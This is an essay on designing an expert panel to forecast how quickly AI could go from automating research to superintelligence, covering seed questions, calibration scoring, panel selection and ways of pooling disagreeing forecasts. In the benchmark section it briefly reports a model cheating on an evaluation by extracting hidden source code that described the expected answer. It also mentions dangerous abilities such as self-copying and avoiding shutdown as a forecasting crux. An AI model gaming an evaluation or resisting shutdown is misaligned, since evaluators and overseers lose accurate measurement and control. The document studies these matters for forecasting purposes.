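A panel on transition speed would need seed questions about related quantities. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by subject and timing, and they rank predictions about the same subject as the target question highest. For example, experts who have to estimate what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 can first estimate the shares for 2015 to 2018, a month before an official report publishes them. When that isn't possible, analysts use a neighbouring subject. In one study, experts had to estimate a parasite's effect on a species of oyster without any data on it, so the seed questions were about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species.

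An AI panel would also have to use seed questions from neighbouring subjects. The best available seeds are predictions about those subjects, but some would probably have to be about past values, which Hanea and Nane consider a last resort when they come from a neighbouring subject.

### What makes a seed usable

No panellist should know the answer to a seed question or be able to look it up. In the training slides *How to conduct a classical model study*, Colson (2016) suggests drawing such questions from existing data. One example starts from an American survey in which mothers stopped breastfeeding after 9.12 weeks on average. The expert has to estimate the average for the survey's 1,583 breastfed only children. Although the data existed, an expert was unlikely to have seen that figure.

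The answers to seed questions also have to be known in time. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, an answer at the end of that year might come too late. A panel that met in January 2027 could reasonably require answers by the end of April.

The classical model needs quantities that can take many values. Suppose an expert expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower whole number is zero, but giving zero as the 5% quantile implies a one-in-twenty chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. A question about how many of ten AI-designed tests METR's staff will find useful would have the same problem, since they found none useful in November. Seeds should also match the format of the target, so several should be lengths of time.

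The wording of a seed question has to specify how the organisers will determine the answer. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Two experts could have disagreed about which figure counted. Organisers should therefore ask AI specialists to check the wording, but those specialists can't then join the panel, which is a real loss in a small field. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that few people know both a specialist subject and AI development well.

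Finally, each seed should be about something that could speed up or slow down the transition. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. They interviewed 24 people about which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how much each outcome would change their own view. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

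The same test would work for transition speed. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance that the transition will take less than a year. One seed question has a 40% chance of a high answer, which would raise that figure to 45%, and a 60% chance of a low answer, which would reduce it to 20%. The expected change is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 percentage points. Another seed question has a possible answer that would raise the figure to 90%, but the expert gives that answer only a 1% chance, so the expected change is about 1 point. The first question is a much better choice, even though the second could change the estimate more.

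Even good questions may provide little information about the distant future. The best one in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison scored only about 6% of the maximum.

### Benchmark scores and time horizons

Benchmarks are the easiest source of seeds, because several organisations publish results every few weeks.

> What is the longest time horizon at 80% success, in hours, that METR will publish between 1 February and 30 April 2027? Only estimates that use METR's task set as of 1 January 2027 and count detected cheating as failure qualify.

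> By how many points will the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise between 1 January and 30 April 2027?

> METR's public data include tasks that take a human more than four hours. In what percentage of its attempts at those tasks did Claude Opus 4.5 succeed?

The clause about cheating is there because METR (2026) found in a June evaluation that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The organisers would also need a spare question, because METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or not at all. The third question applies Colson's idea to data that anyone can download, so experts would have to answer it live, with a facilitator on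 the call.

Staff at AI companies may have seen unreleased models' scores, and METR's staff may know results before publication. Neither group should answer questions it has inside information about.

These seeds test whether an expert can judge the pace of visible progress, which they could do by extending a trend line, without any view on feedback loops. Good benchmark results also don't guarantee good results at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Kinniment and colleagues add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so benchmark seeds may become less reliable as the transition approaches.

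### Unpublished trial results

A trial can measure one of the mechanisms, and until publication only the people running it know the result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a suitable design. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

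This design avoids a problem that spoiled METR's second developer trial, in which many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Here everyone does the same task and has an AI. But the result compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

The pilot's result is public, but the organisers could commission new trials and keep the results sealed until the experts have answered. Some of the new trials could use AI agents alone.

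> Two groups of researchers try to speed up the same training program, one using Fable 5 and the other using the best model available in February 2027. How many hours of active work will the second group need to match the first group's eight-hour result?

> Two teams of identical AI agents, one with 8 agents and one with 64, spend 24 hours trying to speed up the same training program. Each team has the same total computing power for experiments. After how many hours will the larger team match the smaller team's final result?

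> Two equal teams of AI agents do the same task for 24 hours, but one has ten times as much computing power for experiments. After how many hours will that team match the other team's final result?

The second question tests how well research labour works in parallel, described by the exponent λ in the growth equation. If eight times as many agents made progress eight times as fast, the larger team would need 3 hours. If progress grew only with the square root of the number of agents, it would need about 8.5 hours. The third question concerns the dispute over experiments. An expert who thinks computing power is the main limit on research should answer close to 2.4 hours, and one who thinks it hardly matters should answer close to 24.

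Jackson and colleagues suggest using trials in a similar way to check parts of a risk model when nobody can check the whole. An expert who answers these questions well has shown some understanding of what might slow down automated research. But the trials would be small and short. Chan and colleagues point out that cheap experiments may reveal little about what works at the scale of leading models, so a shortage of computing power might not matter in a 24-hour trial but could be decisive in a real company. The organisers should also tell experts to predict the trial's published estimate, including the effects of chance, because the forecasts will be scored against that number.

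### Laboratory indicators

AI companies have the data most relevant to the start of the transition. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They also list figures that companies should report to governments and auditors, including how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Economists need that breakdown to estimate the returns to research effort.

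> What percentage of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2027 will AI complete with only high-level human supervision, by the definition the company used for its August 2026 figure of 26%?

> In the last three months of 2026, what percentage of the computing power that a named company used for research and development went to running AI systems that were doing research?

> How many times as much computing power did the company's median experiment use in December 2026 as in December 2025?

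Employees may know such figures, or could find them out in minutes, while outsiders have to guess. The first question is fairer than the other two because even an insider has to forecast the answer. For the other two, it would be simplest to choose a company with no current or recent staff on the panel. Letting employees skip questions about their own company would leave them with fewer seeds than the other experts, and the analyst would have to adjust for that before comparing scores.

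Companies may not agree to release the answers. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's assessment by saying that the evidence could help other developers. An independent evaluator with access to the answers could score the experts in private. But publishing every expert's quantiles and the bins that the answers fell into would reveal the secret figures to within a narrow range. The evaluator could publish only the final scores, but outsiders would then have to trust the scores without being able to check them.

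The pace of AI progress would be the most relevant indicator, but METR's estimate of it is too imprecise to score experts against. Other laboratory indicators measure progress close to the start of the transition, but they are much less informative about what happens afterwards. An expert might correctly predict when AI will do 90% of a company's research and still be wrong about whether the last 10% will take a month or a decade.

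### Compute, revenue and adoption

Financial and industrial figures are easier to verify. Anthropic recently became a public company, so it has to publish its revenue. Epoch AI tracks chip sales, data centres and polls on AI use.

> What revenue, in billions of US dollars, will Anthropic report for the first three months of 2027?

> By what percentage will the total computing power of AI chips sold in the last three months of 2026 exceed that of chips sold in the same months of 2025, according to the first estimate Epoch AI publishes after 1 February 2027?

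> In a poll that the organisers commission for March 2027, what percentage of employed American adults will say they used AI at work on at least three days in the previous week?

Finance staff and chip suppliers might know some of these answers early, but few of them would be on the panel. These questions also seem to test a different skill from benchmark questions, since participants in AI Digest's 2025 survey did much better on benchmarks than on revenue.

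Growth in computing power is directly relevant, because an expert who expects the feedback loop to fade without new hardware needs to know how fast hardware is arriving. Revenue is indirectly relevant, since it pays for the hardware. A question about revenue from deep learning ranked third in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison, although the forecasters there were thinking about extinction rather than speed. Adoption at work is even less directly relevant, and would be a better seed for the second interval that a panel might estimate, which ends with a visible effect on the economy.

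### Historical lags

AI has already gone from human level to far beyond it in some narrow fields. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time from beginner to superhuman play at more than 30 years. On an image recognition test, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) puts the time from untrained to trained human level at 3 years.

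These figures would make poor seeds because anyone can find them online, and some panellists will remember them. Most also start at beginner level, whereas the transition starts when AI matches expert researchers. Organisers could compile new figures from game records and old benchmark results.

> In shogi (Japanese chess), how many months passed between the first program to beat a professional player in an official game and the first program that would be expected to score 90% against the best human?

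> The organisers have listed 20 benchmarks on which AI has passed the average human score. Across these benchmarks, what is the median number of months between AI first passing that score and AI first making half as many errors as the average human?

The organisers would have to settle their definitions before compiling the answers. The strategy video game StarCraft shows why. Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for AI to go from beginner to superhuman play, ending in 2018. AI Impacts (2020) summarizes apparently the same history as about twenty years from beginner to "high professional level". If the AI of 2018 was only as good as a strong professional, the lag to superhuman play was longer than Korzekwa's figure.

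This is the only family of seed questions whose answers are the same kind of quantity as the target. It tests whether experts know how much such lags vary, and published lags range from 3 years to more than 30. But people wrote the game programs, and a better Go program didn't make its programmers any faster. Every case therefore lacks what would make a transition fast, so an expert who relied on these lags alone would probably expect too slow a transition.

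### When one surprise affects every seed

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent, but one unexpectedly good AI model could raise benchmark scores, speed up a trial and increase revenue in the same month. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which usually assume that AI capabilities are independent although they tend to improve together.

In the extreme case, all ten seeds always fall into the same bin. A perfectly calibrated expert then has a 10% chance that they land in one of the two outer bins, which gives a calibration score of less than one in a trillion. Otherwise they land in one of the two inner bins and the score is only about 0.001, so the expert fails the test either way.

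Calleo, whose paper appeared in October, shows how to adjust for less extreme cases. The key quantity is the correlation between seeds that remains after allowing for what the expert knew. From these correlations Calleo calculates a design effect, δ, which is the factor by which dependence reduces the information in a set of N seeds:

effective number of seeds = N / δ

The analyst then divides the statistic behind the calibration score by δ. The "calibration power" setting that Aspinall used on Montserrat does the same calculation. A power of 0.5 corresponds to a design effect of 2. Hanea and Nane advise using the setting only to compare studies with different numbers of seed questions, but Calleo justifies it statistically and shows how to estimate the right value from data.

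For the imaginary Experts A and B, a design effect of 2 lowers B's statistic from 21.1 to 10.6 and raises B's calibration score from about 0.0001 to 0.014. A's score rises only from 0.83 to 0.93, so the ratio of A's score to B's falls from more than 8,000 to about 65. A is still clearly ahead, but the evidence is much weaker than it looked.

Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem. For the usual four bins, Calleo proves that

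effective number of seeds < 3.684 / ρ

where ρ is the lowest correlation between any two seeds, provided that it is above zero. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, the effective number stays below 15, and at 0.5 it stays below about 7, even with a thousand questions. These are upper limits, and the real number can be lower. With 20 seeds and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, Calleo's full formula gives an effective number of only about 4.

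Calleo also estimated the effect in three real studies. In one, 15 experts answered 21 seeds about political violence, eight of which were the numbers of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different parts of the world. The 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. All the experts had scored below 0.001, and after correcting for dependence only one came close to 0.05, so the panel still looked poorly calibrated. In a study of oil and economic growth, where 20 seeds were also worth about 11 independent ones, the correction raised the best expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107.

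The correction is limited because a single set of outcomes can't distinguish an unusual few months from a general tendency to underestimate AI. Either could make nearly every answer higher than the experts expected. Records from other periods could help, and they suggest that the amount of dependence varies. All four AI results in the 2022 forecasting tournament surprised people in the same direction, but in 2025 some benchmarks rose faster than the median forecast and one rose more slowly.

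Calleo recommends recording the attributes of each seed question, such as its region, period and type of quantity, because seeds that share attributes tend to be correlated. A panel of AI experts could record each seed's company, date and type of measurement.

### Whether the skill carries over

Sarma and colleagues raise the most serious objection to seed questions about AI. A forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions, such as next year's score on a benchmark, but poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. They also cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

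The classical model relies on the assumption that skill carries over from seed questions to target questions. That assumption is especially doubtful for AI, because the transition could change the relationships experts have learned. An expert who has watched human researchers improve AI for ten years may forecast next quarter's progress very well, but that experience could mislead them once AI does all the research.

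The objection is stronger against good scores than against bad ones. If an expert's 90% ranges miss half the answers about the next three months, there is no good reason to take that expert's 90% range for a far less familiar event at face value. A good score shows only that the expert doesn't make this mistake on familiar questions. But an economist who scores badly because they know little about chip sales might still have the best argument about diminishing returns, and the panel could use that argument without giving much weight to the economist's numbers.

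Organisers can test part of the assumption by calculating the weights without one whole family of seeds, checking how the weighted pool does on that family, and repeating this for each of the others. Calleo explains that it is better to hold back related seeds together because, if the analyst splits them at random, the same surprise affects both halves and experts who happened to be right about it score well. If weights based on benchmarks, revenue and historical lags also improved predictions of trial results, that would be some evidence that the skill applies across different questions about AI.

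As a second test, the organisers could ask experts to forecast the same quantity one, three and twelve months ahead. Some experts might not widen their ranges enough, so that the ranges contain the truth at one month but miss it at three. Those experts would probably be overconfident about a transition that might take years. The twelve-month results would arrive too late to set the first weights, but the organisers could use them to revise the weights if the transition hadn't started by then.

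Neither test covers a change in how AI progress works. An expert who expects a rapid feedback loop and one who expects a hardware bottleneck after full automation could still get identical scores. The trials that vary computing power and the number of agents are the most likely to distinguish them, because the two views may predict different results even now. But if the bottleneck appears only at a larger scale, those trials won't reveal it either.

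### A set of 18 seeds

Colson suggests at least ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 when the panel has no more than 35 target questions and meets for at least a day. A set of 18 would allow several questions from each family without exhausting the experts.

| Family | What it tests | Who might know the answer | Distance from the target | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Pace of visible progress | Staff at AI companies and METR | Far; covers the period before the transition | 3 |
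| Unpublished trials | Effects of better AI, more agents and more computing power on research | The people running the trial | Closest in mechanism, but small and short | 5 |
| Laboratory indicators | How far automation has gone | The company's staff | Close to the starting point only | 4 |
| Compute, revenue and adoption | Growth of hardware and the money to pay for it | Finance staff and chip suppliers | Moderate for computing power, far for adoption | 3 |
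| Historical lags | Time from human level to superhuman | People who have studied that field | Same kind of quantity, different cause | 3 |

The trials get the most questions because they come closest to the disputed mechanisms. At least six of the 18 answers, such as the historical lags and last year's laboratory figures, should already exist when the experts respond, so that surprises in early 2027 can't affect them.

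Spreading the seeds across families also makes them more informative. If the correlation between every pair were 0.5, Calleo's formula would give 18 seeds an effective number of about 4. If seeds had a correlation of 0.5 within each family and none between families, the number would be about 11. Adding a correlation of 0.2 between families, which seems plausible when the same AI models affect most of them, would reduce it to about 7. These correlations are guesses, so the organisers should calculate the scores for several values.

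With so few effective seeds, the panel could identify only large differences between experts. Calleo simulated experts whose 90% ranges were about two-thirds as wide as they should have been, so they contained the truth just over 70% of the time. With 30 independent seeds, the test gave 65% of these experts a score below 0.05. With 30 seeds that tended to move together, a version of the test that allowed for this flagged only 34%, and it would flag fewer with 18 seeds. An expert like B, whose ranges missed seven answers out of ten, would usually stand out, but someone whose ranges were a little too narrow usually wouldn't.

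The set could also show whether the panel as a whole tends to expect too much or too little progress, although one unusual quarter could produce the same pattern. If company researchers did better on laboratory indicators and economists did better on revenue, that would be a reason to weight them differently on different parts of the transition question. A high score wouldn't show that an expert is right to expect a transition of six months rather than ten years, because none of the 18 answers depends on what AI does after it has taken over the research.

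## Weighting and combining experts who disagree about transition speed

Seed questions can't settle a dispute between two well-calibrated experts when one expects the transition to take one year and the other expects sixteen. Panel organisers should therefore decide how to combine such answers before they see them. Their choice of whom to invite can change the combined answer as much as their choice of formula.

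### Choosing the panel

Staff at leading AI companies have seen unreleased models and know how much research AI already does. Academics know the technical obstacles and have less reason to accept a company's account of its own progress. Economists have studied automation and diminishing returns to research in other industries. Superforecasters have practice in turning arguments into probabilities. A panel needs all four groups, since no one group has all of this knowledge. Jackson and colleagues report from their workshop on AI risk modelling that specialist knowledge and an understanding of how AI changes a field often belong to different people.

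Each of these groups has interests that could bias its forecasts. Many AI company employees own shares that would gain value if investors expected rapid progress. An employee who fears regulation might instead tell a government that the transition will be slow. Researchers at AI safety charities may depend on donors who worry about a fast transition, and an academic who has publicly predicted decades of slow progress has a reputation to protect. The organisers can't find people without interests, but they can publish each panellist's employer, shareholdings, funding and past forecasts, and limit any one employer to two seats. They can also recalculate the result leaving out each group in turn.

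The people running the panel need to be independent too. Workshop participants said that an organisation shouldn't provide services to an AI developer and later audit it. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells evaluations to AI companies shouldn't choose the panel or write its questions. Participants also discussed copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on many independent models. But the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. Agreeing in advance on a formula for combining the experts' estimates gives sponsors less to bargain over.

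Private knowledge is a harder problem, because an employee of an AI company may have good evidence for a fast transition but be unable to share it. The employee can reasonably use this evidence in their own estimate, but the other panellists can't examine it and may defer to the employee. The organisers could ask everyone to argue only from shared evidence. An independent evaluator with access to the company could also brief the whole panel.

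Profession is only a rough guide to opinion. A survey from the early 2010s, available online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked four groups of respondents when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. Every group's median fell between 2040 and 2050, but the standard deviation within each group was more than a century, partly because a few people gave extremely late dates. The survey asked about dates, not transition speed, and the interviews in 2025 did find company researchers and academics divided over self-improving AI. The organisers should therefore ask candidates for a rough estimate of transition speed before inviting them, and look within each profession for people who expect a fast transition and people who expect a slow one.

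### The IDEA protocol in AI risk modelling

A panel can end up much smaller than its invitation list. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, seven answered every question, and the analysts excluded two people who had misread the question. If only a quarter of those invited give usable answers, a panel of 16 needs 64 invitations.

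The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could create working malware with an AI model's help, given the hardest test task the model could solve. They started from a 25% chance without AI. For each of five tasks, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a private estimate, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise it.

By the fourth task, the final estimates in one group were 55% to 60%, while both estimates in the other were 33%. The higher group thought that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The lower group thought that real malware development is too messy for puzzle-solving to help much. The organisers had assigned people by employer, not by opinion. The groups already differed in their first estimates for the second task, after a single short discussion, so part of the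 gap may be due to who was in which group. But separate discussions may also have widened small differences. A panel on transition speed could avoid this by reshuffling its discussion groups for each topic.

A fuller study takes much longer. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* needed up to a month of part-time work from each expert for one risk model. Superforecasters questioned the experts' reasons during the discussion, which used their forecasting skill without requiring them to know much about the field. Each run of the simulation took all its inputs from one expert, chosen at random with equal probability, which amounts to an equally weighted linear pool. This also keeps each expert's beliefs together, so a simulated takeoff would never combine one expert's estimate of the returns to research with another's estimate of the computing bottleneck.

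The researchers also tested whether a reviewer was paying attention by falsifying 3 of 12 probabilities and the reasons for them. The reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, objected to all three. This test works only when somebody knows enough to recognise a wrong number, and nobody could spot a falsified estimate of transition speed with the same confidence.

Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing it with outcomes, but the purpose of modelling a catastrophe is to prevent the outcome that would test the model. Their workshop favoured using several models with different assumptions. Weather forecasters average such models using weights based on each model's past accuracy, and they get new outcomes every day. Rival models of the transition have no such outcomes, so their weights would have to come from judgment.

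Because experts are scarce, some participants wanted to test AI models as additional panellists. *Scalable Delphi* reports that a conventional three-round study takes three or four months, but a panel of AI models can answer quickly, and again whenever the evidence changes. Panels built from two leading 2025 models predicted the results of cybersecurity tests well, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. But the models' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test, and their estimates differed most from those of human panels on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts. Transition speed is a long-range extrapolation, and an AI panellist would also be judging the future of systems like itself and would come from a company with an interest in the answer. AI models would be more useful for checking the wording of questions. In one case, a gap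 between the human and AI panels led the researchers to an ambiguity.

### One year or sixteen

Suppose half of a panel expects the transition to take about 1 year, with a 90% range of 0.25 to 4 years. The other half expects about 16 years, with a 90% range of 4 to 64 years. Both distributions are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. The camps barely overlap, since 4 years is at the top of one range and the bottom of the other.

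| | Median (years) | 90% range (years) | Chance of less than 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast camp | 1 | 0.25–4 | 79% |
| Slow camp | 16 | 4–64 | 0.7% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 4 | 0.34–47 | 40% |
| Quantile averaging, log scale | 4 | 1–16 | 21% |
| Quantile averaging, in years | 8.5 | 2.1–34 | 4% |
| Linear pool, 68% on the fast camp | 1.7 | 0.29–37 | 54% |
| Linear pool, 68% on the slow camp | 9.5 | 0.43–54 | 26% |

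The equal linear pool puts only 20% of its probability between 2 and 8 years, with 40% on each side. Its median of 4 years is therefore a poor summary. The fast camp gives only a 5% chance that the transition will take longer than 4 years, and the slow camp gives only a 5% chance that it will take less.

Averaging the quantiles on a log scale also gives a median of 4 years, but it hides the split. The averaged distribution puts 59% of its probability between 2 and 8 years, although each camp puts only 20% there. Anyone who saw only the range of 1 to 16 years would think the experts broadly agreed. Averaging the quantiles in years instead of logarithms more than doubles the median, whereas the linear pool is the same on either scale.

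Because a linear pool of well-calibrated experts is too wide, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) suggests narrowing each expert's distribution before combining them. This wouldn't bring the two camps here any closer together. Making each distribution 20% narrower on the log scale would shrink the pool's range to between 0.42 and 38 years, but it would also lower the pool's probability of a transition lasting between 2 and 8 years from 20% to 15%.

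Equal weights also make the result depend on who is invited. The pool's median would be 1.8 years if two-thirds of the panel belonged to the fast camp, and 9.1 years if one-third did.

Performance weights avoid that problem but make the result sensitive to small differences in calibration score. The last two rows of the table assume that the two camps' representatives have equal information scores but calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39. In Hanea and Nane's example, two experts' scores differed by this much just because one got four medians exactly right. Both scores are good, yet the pool's median is 1.7 years if the fast camp has the higher one and 9.5 years if the slow camp does. Performance weights can reduce the influence of badly calibrated people within a camp, but small differences in score shouldn't decide between camps.

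The 2017 survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used an equally weighted linear pool, as did the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The 2019 survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* instead used the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each date. This limits the influence of outliers, but it works badly when experts split into two camps. If five experts belong to the fast camp and four to the slow one, the result is exactly the fast camp's distribution. If one expert then moves from the fast camp to the slow one, the combined median forecast jumps from 1 year to 16.

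An integrator following the seismic model would ask the experts to divide weight among models of takeoff instead of defending one. Suppose the fast camp's distribution describes what happens if AI research becomes a self-reinforcing loop, and the slow camp's describes a lasting bottleneck. Members of the fast camp give the loop 80% on average, and members of the slow camp give it 40%. The panel's average is 60%, which gives the pooled distribution a median of 2.2 years. That distribution still has two humps, but if everyone accepts the durations under each model, the experts disagree only about how likely the loop is. The drawback is that much depends on the integrator, who has to decide which models to include and whether an expert's weights reflect the evidence or loyalty to a camp.

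### Whether to combine at all

Some analysts would leave the camps separate. David Keith, who has studied climate change and energy policy, argued in a 1996 editorial, *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, that it rarely makes sense to combine experts who hold different models. The share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is right. Averaging conceals how poorly scientists understand the subject, which may be what a policymaker most needs to know. Granger Morgan, who worked with Keith on interviews with climate scientists, recommends running the policy analysis separately with each expert's judgments. If the best policy is the same every time, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. Otherwise, the policymaker should know that the best policy depends on which expert's judgments are used.

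The usual reply is that a government can't follow two distributions at once. By choosing whether to spend money on preparing for a fast transition, it in effect gives the fast camp more or less weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes the related point that decision-makers already rely on forecasts they never state. If the weight is written down, other people can at least challenge it.

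An example shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would prevent $10 billion of damage if the transition takes less than two years, but would otherwise be useless. The spending would prevent an average of $7.9 billion of damage by the fast camp's estimate and about $70 million by the slow camp's. The camps disagree about whether to spend the money, so the government has to weigh their estimates, but it doesn't need an exact weight. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of such a fast transition is above 10%, and giving the fast camp a weight of at least 12% puts the chance above that threshold. If the preparations would prevent $200 billion of damage instead, both camps would support them and the government wouldn't need a weight.

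An analyst can therefore give the government separate results and the weight at which its decision would change. This respects Keith's objection and shows the government how the disagreement affects its decision. The single pooled distribution is still a useful default for the many readers who won't do the calculation, provided the separate results appear beside it.

Another option is to report a lower and an upper bound instead of one probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one known side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET calls these bounds belief and plausibility, and argues that they suit AI risk because ignorance matters more there than randomness. For the two camps, the chance of a transition in under two years would be between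 0.7% and 79%. This range describes the disagreement accurately, but it is too wide to settle the $10 billion decision without further judgment about the camps.

If the analyst does weight the models, they should add a third with a very wide range to cover the chance that both are wrong, because the field is so young. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) gives a formal method for experts with conflicting causal models. Suppose an analyst is 60% confident in the loop and 70% confident in the bottleneck, and the two can't both be right. The chance that only the loop is right is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the chance that only the bottleneck is right is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Rescaled to sum to one, these become 39% and 61%. The method assumes that at least one expert is right, so it discards the 12% chance that neither is, which the third model would keep.

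### Searching for questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow a similarly deep split through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in spring 2023 examining how likely AI is to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in AI-related fields.

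The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. The groups still disagreed even though the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

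Participants also looked for cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Halving the gap would take 13 cruxes that each closed the same share of what remained, and most of the others were weaker.

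The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence of a similar difference between experts and superforecasters. A panel on transition speed should therefore choose some questions that matter to each camp, rather than only those with the highest average score.

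The two groups disagreed partly about something close to transition speed. Both were confident that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The dates are not direct estimates of takeoff, because people could keep control of superintelligent AI for centuries. One reader asked whether AI would count as the main force if humans followed AI advisers that served human interests. The institute lists the sceptics' expectations about superintelligence as a subject for further research.

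Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so the project can't show whether the groups differed because of their professions or their prior opinions. This is another reason to recruit people with both views from each profession.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed effects on beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars who completed 13 such projects. According to the full paper, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. The most common result was a better understanding of the problem rather than a winner. The sample excludes scholars whose collaborations collapsed, so the typical attempt may go worse.

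Even a dramatic result may give little reason to trust one group of experts over another. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave 30%. If AI did solve one by then, the more confident group would have given that result 2.7 times the probability, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should raise that group's weight from 50% to 73%. The result would support the group's judgment of AI's mathematical ability, but would have much less bearing on how long AI will take to get from automated research to superintelligence.

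For transition speed, the most useful near-term questions are those where the loop and bottleneck models predict different answers. The panel has to record those predictions in advance, or each camp could explain the result in its own way afterwards. Suppose panellists agree that a certain result in a trial of AI research teams is three times as likely if the loop model is right as it is if the bottleneck model is right. If the trial produces that result, equal weights on the two models become 75% for the loop and 25% for the bottleneck, and the pool's median falls from 4 years to 1.4.

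### A proposed protocol

The protocol below weights experts and models separately. Scores on the seed questions affect the estimated durations under each model, but every panellist's opinion on which model is right counts equally.

1. Appoint organisers with no financial ties to AI companies. Before anyone gives an estimate, publish the target question, the scoring method and the rule for combining answers, and deposit a sealed copy of the seed questions with a third party.

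2. Contact about 60 candidates for a panel of 16, with four company researchers, four academics, four economists and four superforecasters. Ask them to disclose their interests and give a rough estimate of transition speed. Include both fast and slow expectations in each profession, and pay panellists for their time.

3. Train the panel with practice questions, then collect answers to the seed questions. Have a facilitator present for any question whose answer already exists.

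4. Ask each panellist privately for the chance that superintelligence never follows, and for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the transition's length if it does. Next, ask for the probability of a self-reinforcing loop, a lasting bottleneck and any other model, and for the same estimates under each. Return any answers that contradict one another to the panellist for correction.

5. Hold discussions in mixed groups of up to five people, and change the groups for each topic. Each panellist explains the opposing case until its supporters accept the explanation. The superforecasters question everyone's reasons, and nobody argues from evidence that the others can't see.

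6. Have each camp propose questions that will resolve within a few months. Panellists record how likely each answer would be under each model, and the organisers keep the questions on which the models differ most.

7. Collect a second set of private estimates. Nobody has to agree, and the organisers don't show panellists how their own camp has changed its estimates. In the adversarial collaboration, whether their peers would change their minds was itself one of the most informative questions for both groups.

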